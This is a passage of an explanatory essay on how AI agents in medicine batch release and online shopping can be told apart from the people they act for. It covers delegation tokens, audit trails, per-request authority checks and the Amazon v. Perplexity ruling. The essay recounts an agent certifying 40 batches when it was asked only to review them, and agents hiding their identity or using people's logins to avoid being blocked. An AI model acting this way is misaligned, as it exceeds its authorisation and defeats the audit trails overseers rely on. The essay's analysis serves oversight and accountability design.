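Some researchers think reviewing finished work can't be enough, whatever the firm measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that reviewing their outputs doesn't detect, so people need to supervise AI agents as they work. American engineering boards reached much the same conclusion about drawings. For batch release, the QP could decide which deviations matter before the AI agent sorts the records, then check doubtful records as they come up.

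### What would settle the dispute

To settle the question, a trial would have to measure how often a QP catches errors that an AI agent has missed, under a realistic workload and with a realistically low error rate. No published trial seems to have done this for batch release.

Ten factories could run a trial together. Each would take old batch records with known problems, keep those that its AI agent wrongly passed, and slip 50 of them into its QPs' ordinary work over a year. The QPs would know about the trial but not which records were tests. With 500 tests in total, the researchers could estimate the average share of these records that QPs catch to within about five percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider if the factories differed a lot.

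If the QPs caught 80%, sign-off would be a real safeguard, and the middle view would be right that professionals may delegate this much. If they caught 10%, they would prevent one bad release every two years in the factory above. The signature would still identify someone who answers for the batch, and it might discourage lying, but regulators could no longer treat it as evidence that a person had checked. They would have to either test and authorise the AI agent itself or make QPs go back to reading the records themselves, which would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

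A result around 50% may be the most likely, and it would be harder to interpret because its meaning would depend on which deviations the QPs missed. If they caught nearly every contaminated batch and overlooked mostly late signatures and smudged labels, few regulators would want to replace them.

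## Can records tell the AI agent from the person?

In the 40-batch example, only the pace distinguishes the AI agent from the QP. If the agent had waited half an hour between batches, the audit trail would look like two and a half days of careful work by the QP.

Whichever of the five views is right, someone has to find out who acted. An inspector who thinks the agent's entries are void must know which entries the agent made, and a QP who wants to disown an entry needs evidence that she didn't make it. A patient who sues the developer has to show that its software was involved. Baker McKenzie reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies list the difficulty of tracing responsibility for decisions as a risk of AI agents and urge companies to keep logs.

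### Two versions of the same morning

When the AI agent works through the QP's open session, the batch-record system records the agent's actions in the audit trail under her user name, because that is the only user name linked to the session.

With on-behalf-of access, the agent presents an access token of its own. Such a token is often a short piece of structured text that the factory's login service has signed, so that the batch-record system can detect any change to it. A simplified one for the example might look like this:

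```
{
  "iss":   "factory-login",
  "sub":   "QP-017",
  "act":   { "sub": "review-agent-4" },
  "aud":   "batch-records",
  "scope": "read-records list-deviations",
  "exp":   "12:00"
}
```

The outer "sub" field, short for subject, contains the QP, whose authority the AI agent is borrowing. The "act" field, short for actor, contains the agent. The remaining fields give the service that issued the token, the system that should accept it, what the agent may do there, and when the token expires. (A real token has more fields and gives the time as a count of seconds.)

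Once the QP has approved the agent's permissions, the login service signs the token and sends it to the agent, which attaches it to every request. Before acting on a request, the batch-record system checks the token's signature, expiry time and scope. It then copies the names of the QP and the agent into the audit trail.

| What happens | Entry if the agent uses the QP's session | Entry if the agent uses the token |
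|---|---|---|
| The AI agent opens batch 23 | QP-017 opened batch 23 | review-agent-4, for QP-017, opened batch 23 |
| The AI agent tries to certify batch 23 | QP-017 certified batch 23 | review-agent-4, for QP-017, refused: no permission to certify |
| The QP certifies batch 23 herself | QP-017 certified batch 23 | QP-017 certified batch 23 |

In the middle column, the last two entries are identical, although only one of them records a decision by the QP.

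The scope, not the label, stops the agent in the right-hand column. If somebody at the factory had carelessly added certification to the scope, the agent would still have certified all 40 batches, and the factory would have strong evidence that the QP had certified none of them.

The last entry in the right-hand column is also less reliable than it looks, because it is good evidence of a human act only if no AI agent can use the QP's session. Suppose the factory issues tokens to its official AI agent but lets staff run an AI browser on the same computers. Inspectors would learn to read every unlabelled entry as a person's, but some would come from the AI browser. Labelling some agents and missing others could therefore mislead an inspector more than labelling none.

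### What a delegation token proves

Inside one factory, the login service and the batch-record system already trust each other. South and colleagues designed "authenticated delegation" to work for outsiders too, using three tokens. The first is the ordinary token that a login service issues about a user. The second identifies the AI agent and can describe its limitations, such as being unable to process video. The third is the delegation token, which the user signs herself. It refers to the other two, for instance by containing a digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. It can also include an expiry time, limits on what the agent may do, and a way to check whether she has withdrawn her permission.

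A system that checks all three can confirm that this person allowed this AI agent to do these things until this time. But the QP could sign a delegation token at eight in the morning, before anyone had opened a batch record. However strong the cryptography, the token doesn't prove that she or anyone else decided whether the tablets were fit to sell.

The design would have helped with the misunderstanding that caused the accident, though. People prefer to give instructions in plain language, which an AI agent can misread. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the instruction into strict rules about which files and functions the agent may use, and that the user check the rules before they take effect. "Review these and list anything out of order" might become permission to read 40 records and nothing else. Ordinary software would enforce that rule even if the agent later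 decided that a review included certifying. South and colleagues acknowledge that a user can miss a mistake in the translation, especially if the rules are long.

AI agents also pass work to each other, which complicates the records. The review agent might ask a second agent to examine the laboratory results. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends that the system at the end of such a chain be able to verify every link back to the user, and that permissions only shrink along the way. How to withdraw permission is largely unsolved. If the QP cancels the first agent's access, some kinds of token that the agent has already passed on may keep working. One precaution is to limit the number of times a credential can be used. A credential that worked for only one certification would have limited the accident to one batch, although that certification would have been no more valid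 than the 40.

Even a document that looks like final approval may prove only that the person gave an earlier instruction. The white paper describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs one mandate for what she wants and another for the specific purchase. For tasks she has authorised in advance, the AI agent can produce the second mandate itself, as long as the purchase meets her conditions exactly. That is sensible for concert tickets, but a certificate produced the same way would, like a QP's signed note, prove only the earlier instruction, even though its cryptography is better.

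A firm can't expect to avoid liability by naming an AI agent in the record. An "act" field helps an investigator find the software, but the software can't pay damages or lose a licence. In a related case, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger. As South and colleagues recount, the airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own website.

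### Checking authority before each act

A token's contents stay the same until it expires, even if circumstances change. For example, at 8:00 the AI agent might receive permission to work on a batch, and at 9:05 a deviation in that batch might come to light.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose checking every request on arrival against the AI agent's identity and current authority. Their system stores delegations as a network of relationships, such as which user owns a document, which agent acts for that user, and which files a task covers. A delegation can carry conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "only inside the company network". The system applies these rules on top of the organisation's existing ones without rewriting them. At the factory, the rules could cut off the agent's access to a batch as soon as someone recorded a deviation.

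Ibrahim and Li support the design with mathematical proofs and with speed tests on large artificial networks of permissions. These are good evidence that the checks are feasible, but they don't show that people in a real company would set the rules correctly. One of their examples is an assistant that inherits an employee's right to read documents. If a factory did the same with all of a QP's rights, her AI agent would inherit the right to certify, and the 40 certifications would pass every check. The system can check whether the agent stayed within its authority, but not whether the QP was allowed to delegate that authority.

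A more restrictive design for payments comes closer to recording a decision. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol from the identity company ChainIT, which produced the paper, so it is partly a sales document. An AI agent's session lets it propose payments but never make them. Each payment needs a separate single-use credential tied to the exact payer, payee, amount and other details. If a payment falls outside the limits that a person has set, someone with authority must approve those exact details with a fingerprint or other biometric. Changing any of them afterwards invalidates the approval.

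Adapted to medicines, this would tie the QP's approval to one batch and one version of its record. If the laboratory later corrected a test result, the approval would no longer match the record, and she would have to look again. The approval would prove that she, not the AI agent, had approved that version at that time, but not that she had read it. Cigna's doctors also approved specific denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

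The protocol also lets the AI agent make payments within the limits without human involvement. South's white paper explains why designers want this. A user with dozens of AI agents could face thousands of approval requests, and people who get too many start approving them by reflex. A system can reduce the number of requests by asking only about unusual purchases, but a factory can't do the same with certifications because the law requires one for every batch, even routine ones.

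### Why AI agents still use people's logins

The standards behind the "act" field predate the current generation of AI agents. According to South's white paper, existing methods are adequate for an AI agent that works with a company's internal tools while its user is present. Impersonation continues for more practical reasons than a lack of standards.

Access tokens control requests that one program sends directly to another through a programming interface. Many AI agents instead work in a browser. According to the white paper, these agents bypass the token controls because they look at the page and click, as their users would.

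A proposal called Web Bot Auth would partly fix this by having the AI agent's platform attach a cryptographic signature to every request it sends to a website. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, supports the proposal. The signature would identify the platform, so a website could be sure which company's AI agent sent a request. It wouldn't identify the customer or prove that she had agreed to anything.

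Old software is another obstacle, because a batch-record system from 2010 may have room for only one user name per entry. The white paper suggests placing a gateway in front of such systems. The gateway checks a modern token that names both the person and the AI agent, then swaps it for the simple credential the old system accepts. The old system's audit trail would still contain only one name, while the gateway's log would contain both. An inspector would have to know that the second log existed, and the factory would have to keep it for as long as the batch records.

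Some rules, such as the US patent office's, also require accounts to belong to human beings. These rules are meant to keep records accurate, and they work if staff keep AI agents out of the system. If staff use agents anyway, the agents can get in only through a person's own login, and the record is less accurate than it would be if the agent had its own read-only account.

It is also more convenient for a user to let her AI agent work in a browser where she is already logged in to everything, because that needs no setup. Under South and colleagues' design, she may have to authorise the agent separately at each service, much as she would when setting up a new email program. The white paper adds that several identity companies now sell their own systems for naming AI agents, and that these don't work together well.

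### Amazon v. Perplexity

AI companies also have a commercial reason not to label their agents, because a website that can recognise an agent can block it. This was the main issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own computer and has an optional AI assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the assistant shops on Amazon by taking screenshots of the page, sending them to Perplexity's servers, and getting back instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

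Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon initially identified and blocked the assistant.

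Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It also relied on a similar Californian law.

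On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, although she had indicated the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she banned Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained.

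Chesney relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that combined people's social networks, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The appeals court held that Power broke the anti-hacking law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, so its users' consent was no defence from then on.

The ban on Comet never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban in March, just before it was due to start. On 4 August three judges lifted the ban.

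The judges did so without deciding whether a customer's consent is enough. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and can't access anything in the legal sense. Perplexity compared it with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address without Apple accessing Amazon's store. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't choose where to click, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant. The judges thought that Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. On the evidence so far, the customer accessed them with the assistant's help. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the point, because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

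The judges also had a reason to read the law narrowly, because it is mainly a criminal statute and courts resolve real ambiguities in such statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity broke this law by accessing Amazon, the customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of helping.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents and that the ruling weakens their power to set the terms of access (summarised by MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling, which sent the rest of the lawsuit back to the district court, stands.

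### Whose permission does an AI agent need?

Even after the August ruling, an AI agent may need more than a customer's permission. Smith adds in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access to its store through its terms of service, so a customer who lets an AI agent shop for her may be breaking her contract with Amazon even if nobody is breaking the anti-hacking law. The judges also left open whether a developer with more control over its AI agent could be the one accessing the site, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence.

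A QP has even less power than an Amazon customer to give an AI agent access, because the batch-record system belongs to the factory, which can forbid AI agents whatever she thinks of them. The factory can also let an AI agent into the system, but it can't authorize the agent to certify.

The judges were deciding who had entered a computer when they treated the AI agent as the user's tool, as contract law generally does. Their ruling therefore doesn't establish the attribution view for decisions such as certification. The QP entered the batch-record system that morning and let the AI agent in, but it doesn't follow that she decided to certify 40 batches.

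### The price of labelling every AI agent

Lawmakers could require every AI agent to identify itself everywhere. That would make records more accurate, but it would harm competition, access and privacy.

If every AI agent had to carry a label, a large website could admit its own agents and turn away everyone else's. Amazon v. Perplexity illustrates this risk to competition. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. According to Jones Day, Perplexity claims that Amazon sued to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and its attempts to sell customers extra items. The appeals judges thought the injunction would "impair consumer choice", and they found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

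Amazon's worry is still reasonable, since AI agents do sometimes take actions nobody asked for, and the website may have to deal with the consequences. But the label Amazon wanted was a poor one, because a user-agent string is only text that software sends about itself. South and colleagues consider it insufficient for security, because nobody can verify it. Honest AI agents would label themselves and risk being blocked, while dishonest ones would go on posing as people. A Web Bot Auth signature is much harder to fake, but an agent that doesn't want to be recognised can leave it out.

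Blocking AI agents can also exclude people. South and colleagues point out that some users rely on an AI agent because they can't use a website directly. A blind customer who shops by telling an assistant what she wants would lose access to a site that blocks agents.

The traceability that makes labels useful also reduces privacy. If one login service verifies a person's AI agent at her bank, pharmacy and dating site, it can build a detailed picture of her life. Designers can reduce this risk by giving her a different pseudonym at each site. Cryptography can also let an AI agent prove one fact, such as its permission to see certain medical data, without revealing whom it acts for. These methods make the systems more complicated and are still difficult to combine with existing standards and regulations, according to South's white paper.

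Most of these drawbacks are small inside a medicines factory. The employer already records what staff do in the batch-record system, no competitor is trying to get in, and the QP can't be anonymous because the law requires her name. The factory could require every AI agent in that system to use its own token without learning anything about the QP's private life.

Even there, labels depend on the AI agent using the route that the factory has provided. For the few acts that the law reserves to one person, having the system recognise that person is safer. American rules on controlled drugs already require this, since a doctor must authenticate as she signs. A fingerprint reader on the QP's desk would serve much the same purpose. It would work without the AI developer's help, and software that controls a browser could not supply the fingerprint.

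A fingerprint shows that the QP was there, and the labelled entries help show what she did beforehand. If the audit trail records that review-agent-4 opened all 40 batches and the QP opened six, an inspector can ask her why she was satisfied with the other 34.
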